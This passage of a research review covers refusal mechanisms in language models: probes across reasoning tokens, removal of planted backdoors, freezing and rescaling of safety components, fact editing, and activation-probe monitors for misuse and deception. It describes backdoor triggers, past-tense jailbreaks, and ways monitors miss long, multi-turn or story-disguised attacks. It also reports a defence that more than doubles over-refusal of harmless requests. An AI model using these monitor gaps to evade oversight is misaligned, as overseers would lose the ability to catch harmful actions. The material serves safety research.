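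Starting the reasoning with the word "Safety" cut the rate of harmful answers from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Adding the refusal direction at that first token had a similar effect. The beginning of the reasoning clearly matters, as Yamaguchi and colleagues also found, but the collapse in the signal may not reflect a decision to comply. The reasoning models nearly always began with a word such as "Okay", even when they went on to refuse, whereas a chat model normally starts with the refusal itself. The signal may be lower because the model is about to write "Okay", whether or not it later refuses.

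Both studies included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In these models, one study found that the refusal signal lasted until the end of the reasoning, while the other found that it collapsed at the beginning. The studies evidently measured different things. One used a probe on the last layer, and the other used a set of directions averaged over all layers and taken from a different model.

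*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a third pattern by comparing Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off. In Qwen3-4B, turning reasoning on raised the rate of harmful answers from 15% to 23%. With reasoning off, probe scores separated refusals from compliant replies, especially at the empty space where the reasoning would have gone. With reasoning on, the two groups' scores overlapped when averaged over the reasoning tokens.

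Yan and colleagues also identified heads that attend strongly to this empty space, and found that removing them weakened the refusal signal more than removing random heads did. With reasoning on, one of these heads attended to a formatting token instead. The head seems to change function, but the shift is hard to interpret because they chose the heads for attending to the empty space, which is absent when reasoning is on. Where a head attends also doesn't determine what it contributes.

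### Training a probe at one token and testing it at another

The conflict over where the signal drops points to a weakness in the cliff result. Yin and colleagues trained their probe at the final token of each example, then applied it to all the other tokens. If the model represents refusal differently during its reasoning than at the end, the probe will give misleading scores during the reasoning. Part of the change in score could then come from the probe's failure to transfer rather than from a change in what the model is about to do.

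Neuroscientists have a standard test for this problem. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, recommend training a separate decoder (a "probe" in interpretability research) at each moment of a brain recording and testing each decoder at every moment. The results form a temporal generalization matrix, with a row for each training time and a column for each testing time. The diagonal shows how each decoder performs at the time it was trained on.

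If the brain holds information in a stable code, a decoder trained at any moment works at all the others, and the matrix shows a filled square. If the information passes through a chain of different patterns, each decoder works only near the time it was trained on, and the matrix is filled only along the diagonal. King and Dehaene describe an experiment in which people heard four identical sounds followed by either the same sound or a different one. Decoders could detect the different sound from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after it began, but each one worked only briefly. The later response to a rare melody produced a square. Training a new decoder for every moment and testing it only at that moment doesn't distinguish a stable code from a chain, because the two can look identical on the diagonal.

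Decoders can also do worse than chance when tested at a time other than the one they were trained on, which suggests that the pattern reappears with its sign reversed. A safety probe with this problem would give its highest scores to the wrong replies.

For the refusal cliff, even a matrix with two training times and two testing times would be informative. In an idealized case, with probes that separate eventual refusals from eventual compliance, the AUC values would be as follows:

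| | Trained in middle, tested in middle | Trained in middle, tested at end | Trained at end, tested in middle | Trained at end, tested at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code is stable | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The code changes | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| The signal is lost at the end | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A probe trained at a middle position would fail at the end if the signal were encoded differently there or if it were lost. Distinguishing the two cases requires training a new probe at the end. Yin and colleagues trained at one position and tested at many, which covers a single row of the full matrix of training and testing positions.

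King and Dehaene prefer AUC to accuracy because a decoder trained at one time and tested at another may put every case in the same class while still ranking them correctly. A similar shift in scores could produce a cliff. Suppose refusals score 3 and compliant replies score 1 during the reasoning, and the formatting tokens lower every score by 2. The scores become 1 and −1, so the average falls steeply, but the probe still separates the two groups as well as before.

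Some evidence counts against such an artefact. The drop occurred on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, although both end with the same formatting tokens, and it didn't occur in models with better safety training. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the harmless prompts presumably had low scores already, and a probability can't fall below zero. The ablation also changed what the models wrote, which a problem with the probe's calibration couldn't do by itself.

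The high scores before the cliff are more doubtful. The probe learned from refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies from general conversations. These two sets differ in topic as well as in whether the model refused, so during the reasoning the probe may have detected a harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse.

Ri and colleagues' measurements point the same way. At each position in the reasoning, they compared the states of replies that ended in refusal with those that ended in compliance:

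$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W(t)}$$

Here $\mu_R(t)$ and $\mu_C(t)$ are the two groups' average states at position $t$, and the denominator is the variation within the groups. Because they recomputed the averages at each position, the result doesn't depend on whether a probe from one position works at another. The separation was high at the start, low through the middle and high again at the end, a pattern they call a refusal valley.

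A valley and a cliff can both occur in the same model. If only the compliant replies lose their refusal signal at the end, the average score falls while the two groups move apart. But a valley also means that refusals and compliant replies are hardest to tell apart in the middle of the reasoning, where Yin and colleagues found a steady intention to refuse. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used largely different models, and the Phi and Qwen3 models in Yin and colleagues' study were among those with little or no cliff.

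*Under the Hood* (2018) applied the matrix to an older, recurrent language model to examine how it stored whether a subject was singular or plural until the verb six words later. Probes trained at the five steps in between worked about equally well at one another's positions, but probes trained at the subject or the verb generalized poorly. If the same pattern holds for refusal, a probe trained at the final token would work poorly in the middle of the reasoning.

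The matrix also has limits. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* notes that a failure to generalize shows a change of code only if the noise is stable. A model's activations may well vary more at some kinds of token than at others. When two decoders of brain recordings each work at their own time but not at the other's, *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* interprets this as evidence of different populations of neurons. In a language model, the same result is weaker evidence of different heads, because one head can write different directions at different tokens.

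A full matrix for a long reply would also be large, but it can be summarized by comparing how long each decoder keeps working with how long the information can be decoded by any decoder. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* makes this comparison for speech. If probes trained separately at each token could detect an intention to refuse throughout 300 tokens, but each probe worked for only 20, the code would be highly dynamic, and a monitor with one fixed probe would miss the intention at most of those tokens.

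### What the studies establish about the three possibilities

Most of these experiments tracked a signal or an outcome over time, not individual components. The table lists what each experiment can show about whether a head keeps its function, changes function or is replaced by another head.

| Study | Result across tokens | Bearing on the three possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Haklay and colleagues | A connection's importance varies within the prompt | Rules out equal importance everywhere, but does not separate the three |
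| Lin and colleagues | Different heads retrieve at different steps | Establishes that other heads take over, for copying |
| Hu and colleagues | The refusal signal moves to deeper layers at later tokens | Suggests that other components take over, without identifying them |
| Kompella and Mahajan | A repeated push towards harm detection restores refusal | Does not separate the three |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues; Ri and colleagues | The outcome is often settled early in the reasoning | Does not test components |
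| Yin and colleagues | Some heads suppress refusal at the end of the reasoning | Tests heads at one place only |
| Yang and colleagues | The refusal signal drops at the first generated token | Does not test heads at later tokens |
| Yan and colleagues | A head attends to a different token when reasoning is on | Weak evidence that a head changes its job |

None of these studies tests the fourth premise, that a head which helps to start a refusal does the same job later in the reply. In the retrieval study, which comes closest, nearly half of the active heads in Llama-3.1-8B stayed active from one step to the next, but those heads were copying text.

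The missing experiment would apply King and Dehaene's idea to components instead of probes. Researchers would score the heads separately at, say, the first, fiftieth and two-hundredth tokens of a reply, then ablate the top-scoring heads from each token at all three. They would have to limit each ablation to a few tokens, unlike Zhou and colleagues, who disabled heads throughout the reply. If the heads found at the first token also mattered at the two-hundredth, comparing what they added to the residual stream at each token would show whether their function had stayed the same. If only the heads found at the two-hundredth token mattered there, the important heads would have changed over the reply.

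## Safety measures that remove, freeze or strengthen chosen components

Researchers don't yet know whether a head that helps to start a refusal plays the same role later in the reply, but they already build safety measures on components they have located. Removing components works only if no others can do the same job. Freezing them, so that later training can't change their weights, works only if training can't reach the same result by changing other weights. Strengthening them requires only that their extra output is enough to change the behaviour. Some researchers instead train models so that no small group of components matters much.

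### Removing a planted backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The researchers behind *SafeSeek* planted backdoors in two models with about 8 billion parameters and then searched for the units (heads or neurons) that produced them. Their method gives each unit $u$ an adjustable number $z_u$, converts it to a mask between 0 and 1, and rounds the mask:

$$m_u = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_u}}, \qquad \hat m_u = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_u > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

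Multiplying a unit's output by $\hat m_u$ leaves it fully on or switches it fully off. In the basic version of the search, training adjusts all the $z_u$ together to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{full}}(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{masked}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_u m_u$$

The first term keeps the masked model's predictions close to the full model's, and the second adds a penalty for every unit that stays on. Lowering $m_u$ from 0.70 to 0.69 doesn't change the output, because both values round to 1, so the gradient is zero and training can't use it to adjust $m_u$. The researchers therefore run the model with the rounded masks but compute the gradients as if there were no rounding. If repeated updates lower $m_u$ below 0.5, the unit switches off.

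One method for backdoors trains two masks at once. The first must leave a clean model that answers normally with or without the trigger, and the second must isolate a small circuit that produces the backdoor behaviour by itself. Because the search switches off many units together, it can find both halves of an "or" circuit, where either half is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablating one unit at a time misses such circuits because the other half still works.

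The table shows how often each backdoor worked before and after the removal, on a dataset the researchers had not used in the search.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | A nonsense phrase | 100% → 0.4% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Answers harmful requests | A short string of letters | 96.1% → 5.5% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
| Misclassifies news stories | A poetic style | 100% → 30.1% | 100% → 6.6% |

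The removals took out between 0.08% and 0.42% of the units. In Llama, removing the refusal backdoor lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test only from 72.5% to 72.0%, and the model then answered prompts containing the trigger about as well as it had before the backdoor was planted.

The removal stopped the refusal backdoor on the tested prompts, but the reported figures imply that it left in place nearly all of the circuit that could produce the backdoor by itself. In Llama, this circuit contained about 1.7% of the units, and its overlap with the clean model (the model after the removal) was 1.70% of the units. In Qwen, the figures were about 6.8% and 6.75%. The researchers take the small overlap in Llama as a sign that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities, but an overlap can't be larger than the circuit itself. The units whose removal stopped the backdoor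 were almost entirely different from the units that were enough to produce it, and a little further training might reconnect the remaining circuit.

### Why a backdoor may be easier to locate than refusal

The researchers planted each backdoor with 1,000 training examples, a tenth of which contained the trigger. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The model only had to link one cue to one kind of response, and the training did not reward learning a second route. Refusal comes from much broader training, in which the requests differ in topic, wording and often language. Such training is more likely to produce several partly overlapping mechanisms.

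Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, provide some evidence that the breadth of training affects how easily damage to refusal can be repaired. They fine-tuned models on harmful examples, which weakened refusal, and then tried to repair them by removing the two largest components of the weight change, found by singular value decomposition. After brief training of a limited set of weights, this brought refusals back to between 76% and 100% in four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after this narrow training, but 74% when the training had covered more of the weights and 35% when it had lasted longer. Ordinary variations in the training can therefore make an easily removed change hard to remove.

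A search can still find components that refusal itself depends on. When *SafeSeek* applied its search to Llama's own safety training, disabling about 3% of the heads and 0.8% of the neurons raised the rate of harmful replies from 0.8% to 96.9%. But this also lowered the score on a broad test of knowledge by 5.5 points, compared with 1.6 points for removing the refusal backdoor. A search restricted to neurons found another set whose removal had nearly the same effect on refusals, so the first set is not the only one that refusal depends on.

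In these experiments, the researchers knew what triggered the backdoor and could run the search on 100 examples from the relevant dataset, with and without the trigger. In real use, an engineer who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know what sets it off. Engineers also usually don't know what sets off a tendency to deceive users if it appears only in situations nobody has thought to test.

### Freezing the weights that matter for safety

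Companies often fine-tune a finished model to make it more helpful or teach it a special task, which can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. A seemingly simple remedy is to freeze the safety-relevant weights during that training. In *SafeSeek*, freezing the located safety circuit during helpfulness training preserved 96.5% of the model's safety, according to the paper's summary.

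An earlier experiment was much less encouraging. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) ranked the weights of Llama-2-7b-chat by importance for safety and froze growing shares of them, starting with the most important, while fine-tuning the model on ordinary instructions. The table compares the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful reply after fine-tuning in the two experiments. For Wei and colleagues, it gives the result with the top 67% of the weights frozen, the largest share they tested.

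| Fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Chosen parts frozen |
|---|---|---|
| *SafeSeek*, helpfulness data | 10.2% | 6.2% |
| Wei and colleagues, 10 examples | 53% | 23% |
| Wei and colleagues, 100 examples | 94% | 89% |

The training data were harmless in both experiments, so harmful data can't explain the difference in results, but the fine-tuning eroded safety much less in *SafeSeek*. Its Llama model gave harmful replies to 5.5% of requests before the helpfulness training and to only 10.2% after it with nothing frozen, so freezing could prevent little harm. Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning destroyed nearly all refusals, and freezing made a real difference only with ten examples. The models and the methods of choosing weights also differed, so *SafeSeek* may have found a better set of weights to freeze. Freezing its circuit during fine-tuning as damaging as Wei and colleagues' would test this.

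Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. Lee and colleagues later found direct signs of this in six models. They fine-tuned each model on harmful examples until it stopped refusing. Then, at every step of the reply, they replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state at one layer with the original model's. Replacing the state at an early layer did little, but replacing it from a certain depth onwards brought refusals back. This seemed to show which layers needed protection, so they froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the training.

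With a hundred harmful examples, all six models again refused almost nothing. The depth at which refusals returned had moved above the frozen layers, in Llama-3.1-8B from the middle of the network to near its end. Training had caused the same failure by changing different layers. Freezing still had some effect. A safety classifier rated fewer replies harmful than without freezing, and many replies contained a legal or ethical warning.

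Freezing works better against harmful examples included by accident than against deliberate attacks. When 5% of the examples in a mixed training set were harmful, Llama with its layers frozen learned the new task and still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, close to the original rate. When 15% were harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could therefore use freezing to limit the damage from a few bad examples, but not to stop someone who chooses the training data.

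Lee and colleagues also tested a defence from Li and colleagues (2025), who reported that freezing a band of middle layers during fine-tuning largely preserved refusals. When the training data was harmful, refusal rates under this defence were at most 19% in the four models for which Li and colleagues had identified such layers. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked at least as well. Li and colleagues had fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and backdoor data, which probably explains why the two results differ.

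Another option is to protect the model's internal states instead of its weights. *RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes fine-tuning that holds the safety-relevant directions in those states steady while the rest adapts to the new task. The paper reports substantially better safety after fine-tuning in several model families. This approach requires the refusal signal to stay in the same directions, but the components that produce it can change during training.

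### Rescaling heads

Some models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but comply when the user asks how people did the same thing in the past. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads responsible for this weakness. They built circuits for past-tense requests that the model answered and for those it refused, then selected the heads that appeared only in the circuits for answered requests. These heads seem to work against refusal, like those that Yin and colleagues disabled at the end of a model's reasoning.

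Park and colleagues learned a multiplier for each number in a head's output instead of removing the heads. For example, multipliers of (0.1, 1, 0.5) turn an output of (2, −1, 3) into (0.2, −1, 1.5). They trained the multipliers to make the model refuse past-tense attacks while its weights stayed fixed. With the multipliers still in place, they then fine-tuned the model itself to refuse such requests, and finally removed the multipliers. This is meant to make the model learn a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the vulnerable heads, because those heads are suppressed during training.

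The results for Llama-3.1-8B show both the benefit and the cost. The last column gives refusals of harmless requests that look suspicious.

| Version of the model | Past-tense attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 28.9% |
| Heads switched off | 29% | 34.7% |
| Heads rescaled | 13% | 66.2% |
| Full method | 8% | 66.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 5% refusal examples | 21% | 50.8% |
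| Ordinary fine-tuning, 30% refusal examples | 3% | 80.3% |

Park and colleagues' method more than doubled over-refusal, although they describe it as minimizing over-refusal. It preserved the model's general knowledge. To estimate what targeting the heads adds, one can compare the full method with a straight line drawn between the two versions that used ordinary fine-tuning. At the full method's level of over-refusal, the estimated attack success rate on that line is about 11%, not much more than the 8% observed with the full method. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate is about 22%, against 8% for the full method, so the advantage is clearer there.

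The trained Llama model also resisted two kinds of attack that don't involve tense. Park and colleagues regard this as good generalization. It may equally mean that the model became more likely to refuse requests in general, which would fit the rise in over-refusal.

The circuits rebuilt after training contained almost none of the heads first identified. Some of the missing heads distinguished past from present tense slightly better than before, so they evidently still encoded tense, but the model no longer used them in the same way. Part of the change could be noise, since repeated circuit searches often give different results even on an unchanged model. Still, inspecting the model after such a repair requires locating its components again.

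In *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, Chu, Sun and Weng scaled up heads that respond to harmful content and heads that contribute to refusals, instead of weakening heads that oppose refusal. In a Llama 3 model, the share of safe replies rose from 77% to 99% under one automated attack and from 15% to 99% under another. A model that refused every request would score 100% on this measure, so interpreting these figures requires a matching test on harmless requests.

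The main risk of both methods is that rescaling the chosen heads also changes any other functions they have, on harmless requests or later in a reply.

### Spreading safety over many heads

If disabling a few attention heads can stop a model from refusing, one response is to make refusal depend on more heads. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, tried this on four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families by applying dropout to whole heads during training. Each head had a 50% chance of being turned off for each harmful request, so the model had to learn to refuse with about half its heads randomly disabled. All heads stayed on for the harmless examples.

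Before this training, harmful replies increased quickly as the researchers disabled the heads that contributed most along the refusal direction, but afterwards they increased much more gradually. The models also resisted jailbreaks better. Attacks that had succeeded against Llama 3 in 74% to 100% of cases now succeeded in at most 1.3%, although one attack still worked against Qwen 2 in 21% of cases. Over-refusal hardly changed (from 62.6% to 60.2% in Llama 3), which makes this result more attractive than the one for rescaled heads.

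It is less certain that spreading caused the improvement. The main comparison is between the trained models and the originals, so the extra safety training may account for some of the gain. Dropping heads during training could also have shifted some of the safety function to the MLP blocks, but the ablations covered only attention heads.

Huang and colleagues found safety heads mainly in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues found them mostly in early layers. Huang and colleagues measured how much a head writes along the refusal direction, while Zhou and colleagues measured what changes when a head is disabled. An early head that detects harmful content may write little along the refusal direction but still be needed by the later heads that do. A defence that protected only the heads found by one method would leave those found by the other exposed.

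Spreading a safeguard across many components makes it sturdier but harder to locate and check. Suppose again that refusal requires a total of 2 units along the refusal direction. In one model, two heads write 1.5 units each. Removing either one stops the refusal, so single ablations identify both, and an engineer can check after every update that they still work. In another model, 30 heads write 0.1 units each. The model keeps refusing until 11 of them are removed, but every head scores zero in single ablations because removing one doesn't stop the refusal. If an update disables eight heads, the model still refuses every test request, even though its total has fallen from 3 units to 2.2, just above the 2 it needs.

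An attacker who wants to disable the safeguard faces the same difficulty as the engineer, which is why Wei and colleagues suggest making safety-critical regions hard to isolate. The engineer can partly make up for the loss by measuring the total along the refusal direction instead of the individual heads. In the example, this would show the fall to 2.2 but not which heads had failed, and it would be misleading if the update had also changed the direction.

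### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Research on editing facts most directly tests whether locating a component shows where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. To locate a fact such as "Paris is in France", they added noise to the model's representation of "Paris" so that the model no longer gave the answer. They then restored the original states in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability of "France" returned. This method, called causal tracing, is a form of activation patching.

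Next they edited the weights of one MLP layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}$$

An edit that raises the false answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.8 gets a success score of 0.75. Edits generally did not work better in the layers where tracing found the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer the editing method normally uses, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

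One reason for the weak relationship is that editing worked almost everywhere. The average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This also helps show that many layers can be edited successfully whether or not they store the old answer, because an edit only needs to write a strong enough signal for the new one. Hase and colleagues also tried several other editing tasks. In the one designed to resemble tracing most closely, the tracing results predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer mattered far more.

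Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the outcome depends on which kind of component is chosen. They agree that editing components found by tracing effects on the output often works no better than editing the whole model. Such tracing tends to pick components that turn stored knowledge into an answer. Guo and colleagues instead picked the MLP layers that first add the fact to the model's internal state. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they found these layers by training probes at each depth and noting where the probes' accuracy rose sharply.

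They then trained only the chosen components to give a different sport. On multiple-choice questions, which they had not used for the edit, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer at least 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. They also retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited using output tracing recovered up to 63% of the original facts, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. In the models edited using output tracing, a probe could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. The relearning result comes from only one of their tasks, because relearning on the others was too easy or too hard to distinguish the methods.

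*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that edits guided by causal tracing also tend to change similar but unrelated facts. It proposes selecting individual neurons instead of layers, which reduced these side effects but made the model's text somewhat less fluent.

Refusal is similarly divided between early components that detect harm and later ones that write the refusal. If an unwanted behaviour such as deception is organized in the same way, removing the components with the largest effect on the output may not eliminate the behaviour. The model might stop producing the deceptive answer in the tested format while the earlier computation continues and reaches the output by another route.

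### Tests for a removal

An engineer who removes components to eliminate a behaviour needs evidence that the behaviour will not return under other conditions. Five tests check for the ways the removals described so far can fail.

| Test | Procedure | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ablations | Score the remaining components again after the removal, then remove those that have become more important | A substitute produces the behaviour |
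| Several ablation types | Compare zeroing with average values and with values from other inputs | Zeroing stops the behaviour only by disrupting later layers |
| New inputs | Change the topic, wording, language and question format | The removal covers only the sampled prompts |
| Full-length generation | Let the model write complete replies and inspect the later parts | The behaviour begins after the first few tokens |
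| Further training | Fine-tune the edited model and test it again | The behaviour returns quickly |

Each test also needs a comparison with an equally large removal elsewhere in the model, and a check that the model still works. In one version of the *SafeSeek* search, which did not round the masks, the backdoor's success rate and the model's score on the mathematics test both fell to zero because the model had stopped producing sensible text.

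The main removals in *SafeSeek* did well on new inputs and general ability, and its search tested units jointly. But *SafeSeek* removed units only by switching them off, and it did not retrain the cleaned models on the backdoor to see how easily the backdoor came back. Because nearly all of the self-sufficient circuit remained, retraining would be the most informative next test.

Measures that have to withstand an attacker need further checks. Lee and colleagues recommend testing a defence against someone who knows how it works and reporting the range of conditions in which it holds. They also want the defender to have a way to notice when it fails. Their own warning signal, based on the shape of the weight change, flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs when set to raise few false alarms.

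Further training is the hardest of the five tests to interpret, because any model can learn a backdoor from enough examples. Guo and colleagues could retrain on half the athletes and test on the other half because one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's. A backdoor with a single trigger can't be split this way, so the engineer would have to give the same training to a model that never had the backdoor and compare how many examples each model needs. If the edited model needs far fewer, the removal has left part of the mechanism behind.

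## Monitors that read chosen layers and token positions

Engineers who can't be sure they have removed a harmful behaviour can still try to catch it when it occurs. A monitor built on a probe usually reads the residual stream at one layer, so it doesn't matter which heads wrote the signal. But engineers have to choose which layers and tokens to read, and a choice that works on test data may not work on other data.

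Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra compute. The model has already computed the activations, so only the probe itself has to be run. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no compute.

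### From many scores to one verdict

A probe can give a score at every token, while the monitor needs a single verdict, such as whether to block a request. The simplest method uses only the score at the last token, and it works if the model has carried everything relevant forward to that position. Other methods pool the scores by taking their mean, their maximum, or the highest rolling average over a few neighbouring tokens. A more flexible method, learned attention, computes a weighted average:

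$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}}$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation at token $j$ after a small network has transformed it, and $v\cdot y_j$ is that token's score. Training adjusts $q$ so that tokens that matter for the verdict get a large weight $e^{q\cdot y_j}$.

Suppose a harmful request takes up ten tokens that each score 4, and every other token in the text scores −2. The monitor raises an alarm if the pooled score is above zero. Learned attention gives each harmful token 50 times the weight of any other token.

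| Pooling method | 20 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | −1.94 | −2.00 |
| Learned attention | 3.88 | 0.01 | −1.97 |
| Highest ten-token average | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean loses the request by 1,000 tokens. Learned attention holds out longer, but even at 50 to 1, ten tokens can't outweigh 99,990.

The maximum never loses the request, but it raises more false alarms. If each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above zero by accident, independently of the others, the maximum will wrongly flag 0.2% of harmless 20-token texts, 9.5% of 1,000-token texts and nearly every 100,000-token text. A rolling average is less sensitive to these accidents. For example, one token at 4 among nine at −2 gives an average of −1.4. But a ten-token window can't capture evidence that builds up over hundreds of tokens unless the model has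 gathered it into the residual stream at some position.

### From short prompts to very long ones

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested these methods at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while the model processes the user's input. The researchers trained nearly all of the probes only on short prompts and conversations. To test long inputs, they buried harmful requests in large amounts of computer code. They measured false alarms on ordinary coding requests padded the same way, to more than 900,000 tokens on average.

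| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Linear, highest exponential average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Learned attention in ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

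The exponential average in the fourth row is a running average that gives half the weight to the newest score and half to all earlier scores combined. The results closely match the arithmetic in the example. Methods that average over the whole text miss almost every long attack, while taking the maximum catches every one but also flags nearly half of ordinary traffic.

The windowed probe in the fifth row is the most informative about stability. It caught 97% of the long attacks, although its training data contained no long inputs. The signal at individual tokens must therefore have survived the change in length, and the failures in the first two rows must have come from the pooling. This is some of the best evidence that a probe can read the same signal at positions very far from those in its training data. However, each harmful request was left intact inside unrelated code, so the tokens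 around it looked much like a short prompt. The probe missed 26% of the attacks in which the harmful intent emerged over several turns of conversation, although its training data included conversations of that kind.

Training directly on long inputs worked about as well as the windows but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither approach reliably caught disguised requests. When another model rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the windowed probe missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifying the text, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

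They also combined the two kinds of classifier in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe. However, attacks that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reach the language model.

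### Following an agent through a long session

An AI agent may work for hours, running commands and reading their results, so a monitor also has to raise the alarm in time. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. The probe reads one layer and carries a small memory from token to token, so each score can depend on earlier messages without being an average over all of them.

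They divided each session into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and a language model labelled more than a million of these chunks as harmful or harmless. After training the monitors, they set each one's threshold to flag about 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set. The table shows how the monitors performed on individual chunks of new sessions.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks flagged | Harmless chunks flagged |
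|---|---|---|
| Probe with memory | 93.1% | 10.8% |
| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% |
| Probe with learned attention | 88.4% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K3, a language model reading the text | 72.7% | 7.2% |

With a stricter threshold, meant to flag only 1% of harmless sessions, the probe with memory caught 65% of harmful chunks.

The probe flagged 94% of the 2,828 sessions that contained harm at some point, but the first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in only 1,586 of them. It came later in 795 sessions and earlier in 279, and the other 168 never triggered one. If the first harmful chunk contains a command that erases a database, a later alarm may help investigators but won't prevent the loss. Some of the early alarms may have been correct, because the researchers found that many of the flagged "harmless" chunks in harmful sessions appeared to contain harm.

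Labels for individual chunks made a large difference. Alfano and colleagues compared probes trained on these labels with otherwise identical probes trained on one label per session, using a score where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In one matched pair, the probe trained on session labels was slightly better at recognizing harmful sessions (0.96 against 0.94) but far worse at picking out the harmful requests within them (0.65 against 0.90). A high score for whole sessions therefore doesn't show that a probe responds at the right tokens.

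Detection worsened for every method as more text preceded a chunk. The probe with memory performed best throughout, but only 29 sessions had chunks with at least 128,000 tokens before them, and late chunks may differ in content from early ones. At the strict threshold, the probe caught 92% of harmful sessions from the researchers' simulated attacks but 73% of those from deployment, even though its training data included thousands of sessions from each source.

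Published designs have converged on ways to keep ordinary text from masking a brief signal. In Alfano and colleagues' comparison, Anthropic's probes use rolling averages, Google's apply attention within windows and then take a maximum, and OpenAI's use learned attention with a decay over time.

### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to label than a request for malware, because a false statement is a lie only if the model has the correct information. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this difficulty by training probes on statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, such as the result of a command. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, including deception games, misreported tool results and false answers to the question "Did you answer accurately?".

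All their probes read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The simpler ones read one token at a time, with a separate probe for each layer, and average the results. The most flexible one, the axial probe, is a small transformer that attends across the tokens of the last exchange and then across the layers, so it can detect a signal whose layer or token position varies between conversations.

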